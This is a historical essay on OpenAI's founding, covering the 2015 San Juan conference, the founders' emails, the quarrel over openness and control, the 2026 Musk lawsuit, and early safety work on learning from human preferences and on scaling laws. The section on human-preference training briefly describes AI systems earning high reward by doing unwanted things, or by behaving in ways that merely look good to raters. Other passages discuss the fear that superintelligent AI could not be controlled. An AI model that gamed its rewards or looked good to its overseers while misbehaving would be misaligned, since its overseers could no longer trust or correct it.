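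The organisers admitted no journalists and promised that nobody's statements would be shared outside the room without permission. The LessWrong post *Slides online from The Future of AI* noted at the time that they had not announced the event until it was over. The secrecy was meant to protect researchers, who risked looking foolish to colleagues if they said in public that AGI might be dangerous, or like salesmen if they said it might be close.

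About 80 people came. Saturday began with overview talks on law, economics, the prospects for human-level AI and its long-term future, followed by three hours on the labour market. On Sunday morning Hassabis and Dileep George of Vicarious, a rival start-up, spoke in a session on how and when someone might create human-level AI. The most contentious subject came at four that afternoon, after two hours of discussion groups, in a session called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?". The speakers were Bostrom, Tallinn, Musk and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. Shane Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky were both on the panel, seven years after they had disagreed about whether to solve friendliness before building AGI. Monday morning covered law and ethics, with Google's general counsel among the panellists.

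The conference's public result was an open letter asking for timely research to make AI robust and beneficial, with a list of research priorities attached. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* (2015) reports that relatively few AI researchers were thinking about safety before the conference, and that essentially everyone there had signed by the end. Thousands of others signed later. This is the organisers' account of their own success, and they had picked the guests. The signatories asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want, but did not ask anyone to slow development, so people who built AI for a living had little reason to refuse. Still, researchers who raised the subject after January 2015 could point to eminent colleagues who had signed, which had hardly been possible the year before. Timelines Wiki counts the letter and the conference among the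 events that made AI safety mainstream that year.

Within days, in mid-January, Musk promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Reviewers considered nearly 300 applications, and on 1 July the institute announced about $7 million for 37 projects. Open Philanthropy contributed roughly $1.2 million of this. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a new centre on AI policy under Bostrom. Russell received funding to study how machines could learn human values, and Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received funding to work on aligning superintelligent systems. Other projects dealt with autonomous weapons and the economic effects of AI. Several recipients had been in San Juan, as would be expected in so small a field, but the overlap also shows how far the conference had set the agenda.

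None of this money went towards building AGI. In January 2015 Musk responded to the danger by paying academics to study it, but by December he was co-chairman of OpenAI. Whatever led him to change his mind, or to add a second plan, probably happened in the months between.

### Did anyone plan OpenAI there?

In 2023 Yudkowsky said that OpenAI came out of a conference about the looming risk from AI, which Musk had attended. He recalled hoping that this might be the moment when powerful people noticed the problem, but he described OpenAI as "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything".

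The attendance list only partly supports this. The table compares the participants listed in the Future of Life Institute's booklet *The Future of AI* (2015) with the people who later mattered at OpenAI.

| Person | In San Juan? | Position in January 2015 | Later part in OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Yes | Head of SpaceX and Tesla | Co-chairman at the launch |
| Ilya Sutskever | Yes | Research scientist at Google | Co-founder and head of research |
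| Paul Christiano | Yes | Doctoral student at Berkeley | Worked on alignment there from 2017 |
| Sam Altman | No | President of Y Combinator | Co-chairman at the launch |
| Greg Brockman | No | Chief technology officer of Stripe, a payments company | Co-founder |
| Dario Amodei | No | Researcher at Baidu | Joined in 2016 |

Musk and Sutskever both spent three days at the Puerto Rico conference, eleven months before OpenAI launched. Sutskever would have been a valuable hire for any new lab, as he was one of the two students who had gone to Google with Geoffrey Hinton after the 2012 auction. No published account describes a conversation between him and Musk at the conference, but participants were promised privacy, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that they didn't talk. The programme doesn't include a session on founding a lab. The only plans that participants are known to have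 made in San Juan were for research, which Musk funded.

Altman's absence from the conference is strong evidence against the idea that OpenAI was a product of it. He proposed a new lab to Musk in an email that May, and that summer the two of them had dinner with Brockman, Sutskever, Amodei, Christiano and Chris Olah. Of the known guests, only Musk, Sutskever and Christiano had been in Puerto Rico.

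The conference probably helped OpenAI in less direct ways. It made safety a subject that serious machine-learning researchers could discuss without embarrassment, so a lab that advertised its concern for humanity could hope to hire good people. It may also have strengthened Musk's belief that AI safety was urgent, since he heard Hassabis's colleagues and rivals treat human-level AI as an ordinary engineering goal. But the Future of Life Institute did not design the lab, finance it or, on the available evidence, know that it was coming. Altman would still have written his posts, known Amodei and been able to email Musk if the conference had never happened. OpenAI's founding owed more to Bostrom's book, which both men drew on when they explained their reasons.

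### The cooperation that OpenAI is supposed to have ended

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation". Markowitz reports in *Will AI save us or destroy us?* that on the day OpenAI launched, Yudkowsky "realized that humanity probably wasn't going to survive".

Musk and Altman announced OpenAI as a lab that would share its work widely, and told the journalist Steven Levy that they preferred many AIs to a few. They were answering Bostrom's argument about power. They reasoned that if everyone had AI, nobody would gain a decisive advantage, and the many could restrain the occasional bad actor. Yudkowsky thought this solved the wrong problem. Nobody knew how to control a superintelligent machine, so it made little difference how many people owned one. Borrowing Musk's image of AI as summoning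 a demon, he described the policy as putting a demon-summoning circle in every household. He also suspected that Musk had chosen the language of openness because friends were calling him a Luddite, but this is a guess about Musk's motives and deserves little weight.

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), published within a week of the launch, made the same objection with a parable. To prevent any one country from monopolising the atomic bomb, the world's elites send every household instructions for building one, and both hemispheres promptly blow up. The parable assumes that AGI is as easy to set off by accident as Alexander's bomb. If AGI turns out to be fairly easy to control, concentrated power is the bigger danger and Musk and Altman were right, but if control takes long and careful work, publishing a design gives it to people who will skip that work. The founders had addressed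 the question *Superintelligence* raised about who would own such a machine, but they had much less to offer on whether anyone could own it safely.

It is harder to establish whether there was any cooperation to destroy. Yudkowsky was in San Juan, but he was speaking six years later about an event he regards as a catastrophe. The best support for his account is the list of organisers and guests. DeepMind's founders helped plan the meeting, people from Google and Vicarious attended the same sessions as their critics, and nearly all of them signed the same letter. That was more goodwill than the field had shown before. But no participant has described an agreement to share safety work, hold back dangerous results or slow down if one lab got close.

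LessWrong readers argued over the tweet in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*. One asked what kind of cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have trashed. Another doubted that the labs would have cooperated over the following six years if OpenAI had never existed. Yudkowsky's defenders explained how OpenAI could have made cooperation harder, but didn't recall specific cooperation that it had ended. They argued that two leading labs are harder to coordinate than one, and that a habit of publishing everything puts pressure on any lab that wants to keep a dangerous result secret. One of them conceded that other labs would probably have appeared anyway.

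One reader also argued that openness could help labs cooperate, because a lab that knows what its competitors are doing can risk stopping to think. He pointed to the inspections that made arms treaties between the United States and Russia workable. The reply was that leading labs can inform each other privately, without telling the whole world and drawing in new competitors. That seems right for the last stages before AGI, although labs that have never shared anything may find it hard to start then.

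People from rival camps still talked politely about safety after OpenAI launched, as they had in San Juan. In October 2016 OpenAI held an informal machine-learning conference with a session on AI safety, and Nate Soares of MIRI was one of the moderators, according to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenAI unconference on machine learning* (2016). The participants discussed giving machines human values, seeing inside neural networks, and weapons. Three months later the institute brought AI leaders together again at Asilomar in California. CSER (2017), the Cambridge centre that had helped with the San Juan meeting, called this one its sequel.

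OpenAI's founding made it very unlikely that everyone worried about AGI would support a single lab. Hassabis had long assumed that one group should build AGI, and at the start of 2015 DeepMind was the only leading lab whose founders shared the safety community's fears. OpenAI's founders shared them too, but they explicitly wanted to prevent any one owner from getting ahead, and they had a famous backer. Support for a single lab might have broken down anyway. Google owned DeepMind, and Facebook, Baidu and Microsoft were all hiring researchers and had not agreed to let DeepMind build AGI first. Some of the safety community, Musk most of all, also disliked the idea of Google owning the one lab that mattered.

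## Was OpenAI founded for safety or to stop Google from being first?

Sam Altman proposed the lab to Elon Musk on the evening of 25 May 2015. He wrote that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that his incubator, Y Combinator, start "a Manhattan Project for AI". The technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, and the researchers would get start-up-style pay if the project worked. Altman added that they would obviously comply with and aggressively support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation".

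The exchange is public because Musk later sued OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages from the court case and others that OpenAI published in its own defence. These messages are better evidence of motive than interviews, though each side had reasons to release some and not others. Altman also knew Musk's fears and had good reason to appeal to them, because Musk was very rich. Still, Altman's blog posts from earlier that year show that he already held much the same views.

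Altman assumed, without giving a reason, that another lab would handle AGI better than Google would. Google's lab was DeepMind, whose founders shared the safety community's fears.

Altman sent Musk a fuller plan on 24 June. The lab would try to build the first AGI and use it to give individuals more power, which he called the distributed version of the future and thought the safest. He wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". He wanted to start with seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology, and a board of five would decide how to use it for the good of the world when the answer wasn't obvious. For the board he proposed himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants. The researchers' financial rewards would not depend on what they built, which Altman hoped would remove some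 of the conflict of interest.

The same email mentions a letter on regulation. Altman thought they should hold it back until the lab was under way, when he expected more people to support it. Musk replied, "Agree on all." The delay may have been good tactics, but in March Altman had been asking governments to regulate the technology, and by June he had put building it first.

### Larry Page and the dinner at the Rosewood

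Musk gave a more personal account of OpenAI's origin when he testified in April 2026. According to Fortune (2026), he traced it to an insult from Google co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species. In the New York Times history by Metz and colleagues, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete one day and the best to win, while Musk thought this would end humanity.

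Accounts differ on whether the argument took place at Musk's birthday party in 2013 or in 2015. The New York Times puts it in July 2015. If that is right, Altman's email came first, and the insult could at most have strengthened an existing plan.

The quarrel supplies the reason missing from Altman's email. If Page did not mind machines replacing people, the caution of DeepMind's founders was little reassurance, because Page's company owned their lab. However, the story serves Musk's interests, since by 2026 he had his own AI company.

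That summer Altman and Musk had dinner with possible recruits at the Rosewood, a hotel in Menlo Park. Greg Brockman has recalled that the guests discussed what sort of organisation could make AI beneficial and whether anyone could still build a first-rate lab from scratch, which they decided was not obviously impossible. Brockman and Sutskever became founders, but the three researchers at the dinner with closer ties to the safety community did not join at the launch.

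Brockman did much of the recruiting. His standard offer in November was a salary of $175,000 plus a small stake in Y Combinator's start-ups. Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one recruit, Wojciech Zaremba, about $1.25 million a year. On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Altman told Musk that DeepMind was about to make everyone "massive counteroffers" and had been "literally cornering people" at the field's main conference. Altman wanted to raise everyone's pay at once. Musk asked whether Sutskever had given a firm yes, and Altman soon replied that Sutskever had just given his word.

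Altman also reported that recruits were responding to DeepMind's offers by saying that it unfortunately didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. People who turn down that much money probably believe in what they are joining. But if a good cause could keep researchers from leaving for richer employers, the founders also had a practical reason to talk about it.

### The announcement and the word "safely"

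On 20 November Altman had proposed that the bylaws require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity, and that the researchers' contracts refer to this rule. Musk didn't comment on the rule in his reply, but said that the lab should be independent of Y Combinator and that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better.

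The two men exchanged drafts of the announcement's opening on 8 December. Musk wrote that the whole point of the release was "to attract top talent". Both drafts included a promise to spread AI technology as broadly as possible, and neither mentioned safety. The announcement had a qualification by 11 December, when *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced it on the Future of Life Institute's website. In that text, the founders wanted AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same wording the next day. The copy now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) has only "as possible".

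The founders referred to safety directly only once in the announcement, with the word "safely". They also wrote that human-level AI could damage society if people built or used it incorrectly, and that the world would need a leading research institution that could prioritize a good outcome for all over its own interest. They didn't mention extinction, research on controlling advanced AI, or the board's veto over dangerous releases, and they didn't name Google as a competitor.

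The founders may still have been afraid. Brockman had told Musk in November that the message needed to appeal to researchers, and that he hoped to "enter the field as a neutral group" and shift the conversation towards humanity winning rather than any company. Many of the researchers he wanted thought the fear of AGI was silly, and some of them worked for Google. The public statement is therefore a poor guide to what the founders believed, though it does show which part of their case they were willing to play down to hire people.

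### The billion dollars

The announcement named Musk, Altman, Brockman, Peter Thiel, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and several others as donors who had together committed $1 billion. Brockman and Altman had first planned to raise $100 million, but Musk told them that would sound "hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending". He said the $1 billion commitment was real and that he would cover whatever the others did not provide.

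| | Amount |
|---|---|
| First plan, late 2015 | $100 million |
| Commitment announced in December 2015 | $1 billion |
| Given by Musk | Less than $45 million |
| Given by all other donors | More than $90 million |

The last two figures come from a March 2024 blog post (OpenAI, 2024). The donors evidently gave about $135 million, or roughly a seventh of what they had announced. Musk put his share at roughly $38 million, including office rent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman testified that he gave $3.75 million at the start.

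The founders had said in the announcement that they expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the billion in the next few years, but money was short within two. According to Brockman's notes of a conversation in November 2017, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash and that the website named people who had given nothing. If his share was right, the lab had run for two years on a total of roughly $55 million to $65 million. Musk had by then suspended his quarterly donations. In 2018 OpenAI raised just under $50 million against a goal of $100 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, a running report on the trial. The donors that year included Hoffman's and Moskovitz's foundations.

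The billion dollars was mainly a signal to researchers that OpenAI could compete with Google, and it probably worked. But it did not pay for the lab, which soon greatly affected the founders' plans.

### How openness was supposed to make AI safer

Publicly, the founders said they would address the danger by sharing the technology, so that most users could restrain the few who misused it. Altman told Steven Levy that he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but that it would be "open source and useable by everyone" rather than by Google alone. This plan can work only if everyone's systems stay roughly equal and people can control them.

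Scott Alexander attacked both conditions in *Should AI Be Open?*. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first and is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can win only if the best researchers join him and give him enough of a lead to do his testing. If he publishes everything, Dr. Amoral can download his work and switch on the AI without testing it, so the most careless person in the field sets the pace for everyone.

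Alexander also considered when openness might help. If AI improves slowly and is easy to control, he argued, openness does little harm but isn't much needed, because a government has time to break up or regulate a company that is becoming too powerful. If AI improves very suddenly, from the intelligence of a cow in January to proving the Riemann hypothesis in February, there is no period in which many equal systems could balance each other. A villain with the published design could seize power if people can control such a machine, which is a reason not to publish it, and if they can't control it, publication removes the time for testing.

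The argument is weakest in the slow case, where Alexander relies on governments to restrain the owner of the best AI. Antitrust cases take years, and a company could become very hard to restrain by then. People in the safety community took this worry seriously. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement within the community and wrote that many people justifiably feared letting a few create AGI and choose its values. Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), judged the short-term effects of more openness mostly good and the longer-term ones complex. But Alexander was right that OpenAI's founders had not explained why they feared a monopoly more than an accident.

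Musk read the objection within weeks, after a correspondent whose name is blacked out sent him Alexander's essay on 2 January 2016 and warned that openness might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders, and Sutskever replied within the hour. Sutskever accepted that if AI took off suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, sharing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as they got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still thought sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied "Yup" to the email.

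This was three weeks after Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. The founders had never quite planned on that. In a June 2015 email, Altman had expected a continuing discussion about what to open-source, and the proposed bylaws were based on the assumption that some technology would be too dangerous to release. In March 2016, Brockman drafted a reply to a Wired fact-checker acknowledging that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Altman had promised the public more openness than the founders privately thought wise, though they weren't hiding a secret plan.

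Sutskever's answer deals with the last stage before AGI, but not the earlier years, when published results can attract new competitors and help existing ones. It also leaves the lab to judge when to stop sharing. A later critic argued in *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* that however dangerous DeepMind might have been alone, a credible competitor made it more dangerous. In January 2018, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Musk's car company Tesla, wrote to Musk that if OpenAI couldn't seriously compete with Google and kept publishing, it might be making things worse by helping Google "for free".

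### The fight over control

By 2017 Sutskever had concluded that progress depended on running very large experiments quickly. He wanted OpenAI to go from 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train neural networks, to 5,000 as soon as possible, and he estimated that AGI might take up to $10 billion of hardware. OpenAI's donors had given only a small part of $1 billion and were not going to provide that much.

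That summer Musk, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit arm. China had also emerged as a second rival. In July Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He wrote that the Chinese would do "whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and that this was perhaps another reason to change course. Brockman agreed, and outlined a path from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and eventually to a government project.

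Musk and the other founders fell out over who would run the company. Musk wanted more than half the shares, the job of chief executive and the right to appoint four directors, against three for the other founders. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps sixteen members. In a December timeline, OpenAI (2024) says that Musk told them on one call that he didn't care about the shares personally but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. Another OpenAI post, *The truth Elon left out* (2026), claims that he surprised his co-founders by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI published both while defending itself against his lawsuit.

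Sutskever and Brockman came close to accepting Musk's terms. But on 20 September 2017, Sutskever sent Musk a letter on behalf of both of them, headed "Honest Thoughts". They told him that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI existed to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk called the letter the final straw. He said he would give no more money until they committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" who paid for their start-up.

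OpenAI's founders then looked for money elsewhere, including through a sale of digital tokens. Altman reported in January 2018 that some of the safety staff were worried about the plan's unintended effects, and Musk, who had supported it, turned against it. On 31 January he wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He wanted to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which he considered the only possible source of enough money, but the staff did not want to work there. Musk left as co-chairman in February. In December he estimated that, without a dramatic change, OpenAI had zero chance of being relevant to DeepMind and Google. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm without him in 2019.

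### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, after starting xAI. He claimed that Altman and Brockman "stole a charity" by using his gifts to build a business that made other people rich. OpenAI replied that he was trying to damage a competitor. Musk asked for Altman and Brockman to be removed and for more than $100 billion, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit rather than to him, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

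The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. Musk told the jury that AI "could kill us all", but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers did not want a debate about AI's dangers, according to WSOC-TV's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*. The lawyers mostly argued about promises, money and honesty. Two former directors testified about concerns over Altman's truthfulness, which is another reason to give his 2015 emails more weight than his later statements.

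Brockman's private journal was the most revealing new evidence. In November 2017, while he and Sutskever were considering whether to commit to the nonprofit on Musk's terms, he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He worried that if they said they were committed to the nonprofit and became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". In the same entry he decided that it would be wrong to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him, and called the idea "pretty morally bankrupt". Musk's lawyers quoted these lines as a confession. OpenAI answers that the founders never accepted Musk's terms, so they never broke a promise to him. The entry shows that Brockman cared about dealing honestly with Musk and badly wanted a structure that could raise money, but it has little to do with whether he feared AI.

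On 18 May the nine jurors decided unanimously, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to bring a claim for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its founding purpose. A claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI breach its charitable trust failed for the same reason, but an antitrust part of the case remained open, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

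### How the two fears became one argument

Sutskever left the clearest signs of a safety motive. In notes of a call with Musk in September 2017, he proposes that the new company's mission should be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is existential risk, and "friendly" was Yudkowsky's word. He said this in private, two years after giving up a great deal of money to leave Google. Yet in July he had sent Musk a list of what OpenAI needed "to be in the business of building safe AGI", which included the best results every year, more processors, more staff and an "overwhelming hardware advantage", but no safety research. He apparently thought that whoever built AGI first would set the conditions under which it began, so being ahead was itself a safety measure.

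"It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a race. In the same email he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and predicted that OpenAI would solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. The prediction was badly wrong, but it helps to explain how he could want both caution and speed, since hurrying adds little risk if safety will be solved that soon.

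Musk's private messages are mostly about who would win. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman wondered in his journal why a man who thought AGI would come first and change everything would not give up Mars to fund it. Musk's demand for control could have come from real fear, since someone who expects the first AGI to rule the world may well want to control it himself. It could equally have come from ambition, and it is impossible to tell the two apart from the emails.

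Altman's motives are the hardest to determine. His messages are short, practical and well suited to the recipient. Sutskever and Brockman were unsure of his motives after working with him for almost two years. In "Honest Thoughts" they asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how it was connected to his political goals.

OpenAI probably would not have been founded without both the fear of dangerous AI and the fear that Google would build it first, whatever the balance between them in Musk and Altman. Early in 2015, the fear of dangerous AI alone had led Musk to fund academics and Altman to ask for regulation, neither of which required a lab. Google's lead gave them a reason to build one. But if they had only wanted to beat Google, they would more likely have started a company that could offer shares than a nonprofit that paid below the market and proposed to give its board a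 veto over dangerous releases.

Altman's first email combined both fears. If nobody could stop AGI, and whoever built it first might decide the future, then an ordinary competitor's lead looked like a danger to humanity and building AGI faster looked like a precaution. This argument requires a belief that somebody else should not be trusted, but very little evidence that the newcomer is safer. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman applied it to Musk. When Musk said goodbye to the staff in February 2018, he told them he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla.

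## What did safety-minded staff and donors do at OpenAI from 2016 to 2020?

In 2017, while Musk and his co-founders were falling out over who would control OpenAI, a funder from the AI safety community, Open Philanthropy, promised the lab $10 million a year for three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would also join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director, according to *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the grant.

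This was a lot of money for OpenAI. The tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show that it spent $11.2 million in 2016, $28.7 million in 2017 and $51.5 million in 2018. A payment of $10 million would have covered about a third of its costs in 2017 and a fifth in 2018. The full $30 million was about four-fifths of the $38 million that Musk says he gave, and more than a fifth of all donations to OpenAI.

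### Why a safety donor paid for an AI lab

OpenAI had first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything, despite noting that most of the lab's work was on advancing the state of the art.

Open Philanthropy expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI rather than from the money. It wanted to be close to the few organisations that did leading research, employed top researchers and were explicitly trying to build "transformative AI", its term for AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It also thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week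 and argue for alignment research and for planning ahead on policy. Open Philanthropy also hoped that safety work at a leading lab would make the subject more respectable and create jobs for people who wanted to work on it.

This is a reasonable case for having an ally on the board. But in its published reasoning, Open Philanthropy didn't consider whether giving $30 million to a lab that advances the state of the art might bring dangerous AI sooner. It did discuss OpenAI's early enthusiasm for distributing AI broadly, which it had disagreed with, and said it was no longer aware of any clear disagreement.

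The grant also involved unusually close personal ties, which Open Philanthropy disclosed. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy based its view that OpenAI was one of the two best candidates "in large part" on what its technical advisers thought, but doesn't say which advisers. Amodei and Christiano were well qualified to judge, but their employer would receive the money.

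Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all its other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) lists a grant to MIRI that October of $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what OpenAI received. Hoffman reasoned that if the money meant little to OpenAI, the lab must be gaining something else, an endorsement as a safety project. The tax filings suggest that OpenAI gained both the endorsement and money it needed, though people who believed it had a billion dollars could easily assume that $30 million meant little to it.

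Moskovitz, whose fortune paid for the grant, doubts that it accelerated AI at all. OpenAI was already more than a year old, and he thinks it would almost certainly have existed without him. Without the grant, he thinks, OpenAI would most likely have run short of cash sooner and started its 2019 fundraising and for-profit company earlier, or its other donors would have given more. He remembers Altman as friendly and open to his joining in, without pressuring him.

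One critic answered him by comparing frontier research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has perhaps a 1% chance of producing an impressive model. On those numbers, an extra $30 million gives a 26% chance of at least one success. The grant matters much less if OpenAI could easily have found the money elsewhere, and the evidence on that is mixed. Musk had suspended his donations by the end of 2017. In 2018 OpenAI raised only half of its $100 million goal and ended the year with net assets of $2.2 million. Other donors would probably not have replaced the whole grant, so Moskovitz's first guess is more convincing. But commercial investors put in far more than $10 million a year once OpenAI could take their money, so the grant may even have delayed its growth a little.

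It is hard to tell what the board seat achieved. Karnofsky was one of eight voting directors that OpenAI reported for 2018. Moskovitz says Karnofsky made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them, but adds that there may be legal limits on what anyone can share.

### The safety-minded staff

In July 2017, four months after Open Philanthropy announced the grant, Amodei described OpenAI's safety team on a podcast as himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) quotes the interview to show that Amodei was worried about AI long before he had a company to promote. Amodei already feared an arms race between labs, and that year he hired an adviser who suggested a coalition to prevent one. He and Christiano had helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a paper that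 treated AI accidents as a subject for ordinary machine-learning research.

The team was tiny, but over the next three years people who shared its concerns took on some of the lab's most important work.

| Person | Position | Main work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Safety researcher, then research director and vice president of research | Learning from human preferences; co-led GPT-2; led GPT-3 |
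| Paul Christiano | Alignment researcher, 2017 to early 2021 | Learning from human preferences, first in games and then in language models |
| Jack Clark | Policy director | Testimony to Congress; release policy for GPT-2 |
| Tom Brown | Engineer | Learning from human preferences; building and training GPT-3 |
| Jared Kaplan | Physicist at Johns Hopkins University, part-time at OpenAI | Scaling laws; evaluation of GPT-3 |
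| Chris Olah | Researcher | Finding out what the parts of a neural network do |

Christiano joined OpenAI after finishing a doctorate in learning theory and later ran the language model alignment team (Filan 2021). He left to do more theoretical work but has recently returned as a director of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.

Clark worked mainly on policy. According to OpenAI's 2018 tax return, reproduced in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, he and Greg Brockman each testified before Congress that year. They discussed shared ethical norms, support for AI development and education, and the need for the government to measure and forecast AI progress.

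Olah's research had the least to do with making models more powerful. He tried to work out what individual neurons in a network respond to and how small groups of them, which he called circuits, combine to perform a task. If this worked on a large model, people could check the model's reasoning directly instead of judging it only by its behaviour.

The other main projects were less easy to separate from capabilities.

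### Learning from human preferences

An AI system trained by reinforcement learning tries different actions and receives a numerical reward for doing well. In a computer game the score can serve as the reward, but a reward for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg is much harder to write down. If the programmer leaves something out of the reward, the system may earn a high one by doing something nobody wanted. This is an everyday version of the paper-clip robot problem.

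Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people judge the behaviour instead. The method has three steps, which run at the same time:

1. The system acts, and the software shows a person two short clips of what it did, each one or two seconds long. The person picks the better one, or marks them as equal or impossible to compare.
2. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
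3. The system trains to earn as much reward as possible from the reward model. It then behaves differently, which provides new clips to compare.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total, R. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. If people keep choosing B, training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit their choices. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the higher-rated one wins.

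Importantly, this took little human effort. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison and between half an hour and five hours for a whole experiment. They judged less than 1% of what the systems did. With about an hour of feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to write a reward for by hand.

Christiano and colleagues gave both a safety reason and a practical reason for the work. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on machines whose goals differ from ours, and wrote that being able to communicate our real objectives would be a significant step towards addressing that concern. They also wrote that overcoming the need for a well-specified reward would "greatly expand the possible impact" of reinforcement learning. A system that does what people want is both safer and easier to sell, so it would have been hard to get one benefit without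 the other. Three of the paper's six authors, Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg, worked at DeepMind.

Christiano never thought training AI systems with human judgements would solve alignment. People can reward only what looks good to them, and some bad behaviour looks good. His more ambitious ideas involved AI systems helping people judge work that was too difficult to judge alone. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training with expensive human judgements was impractical, so he set out to show that the simple version worked.

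Christiano wanted to move the method from games to language, since people discuss their values in words. A first attempt in mid-2017, with help from his colleague Alec Radford, used an older kind of language model, and the results were too poor to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI that summer, led a larger team that got the method working on language models in 2019. Christiano took over the team when Irving left for DeepMind. Some of its members then adapted the method for OpenAI's products, and a later version helped turn GPT-3's successors into ChatGPT, the chatbot released in November 2022.

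### Scaling laws

Before 2020, AI researchers generally knew that bigger language models did better, but not how much better the next one would be. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) by training many models, ranging from fewer than a thousand parameters (the numbers in a network that training adjusts) to 1.5 billion. They recorded each model's "loss", a measure of its error in predicting the next piece of text.

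They found that the loss falls as a power law. For the number of parameters, N, the formula is:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

N_c is a constant that depends on details such as how the software splits text into pieces. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or about 0.95, a reduction of roughly 5%. The same form holds for the amount of training data, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. Each formula works only if the other two factors are not in short supply.

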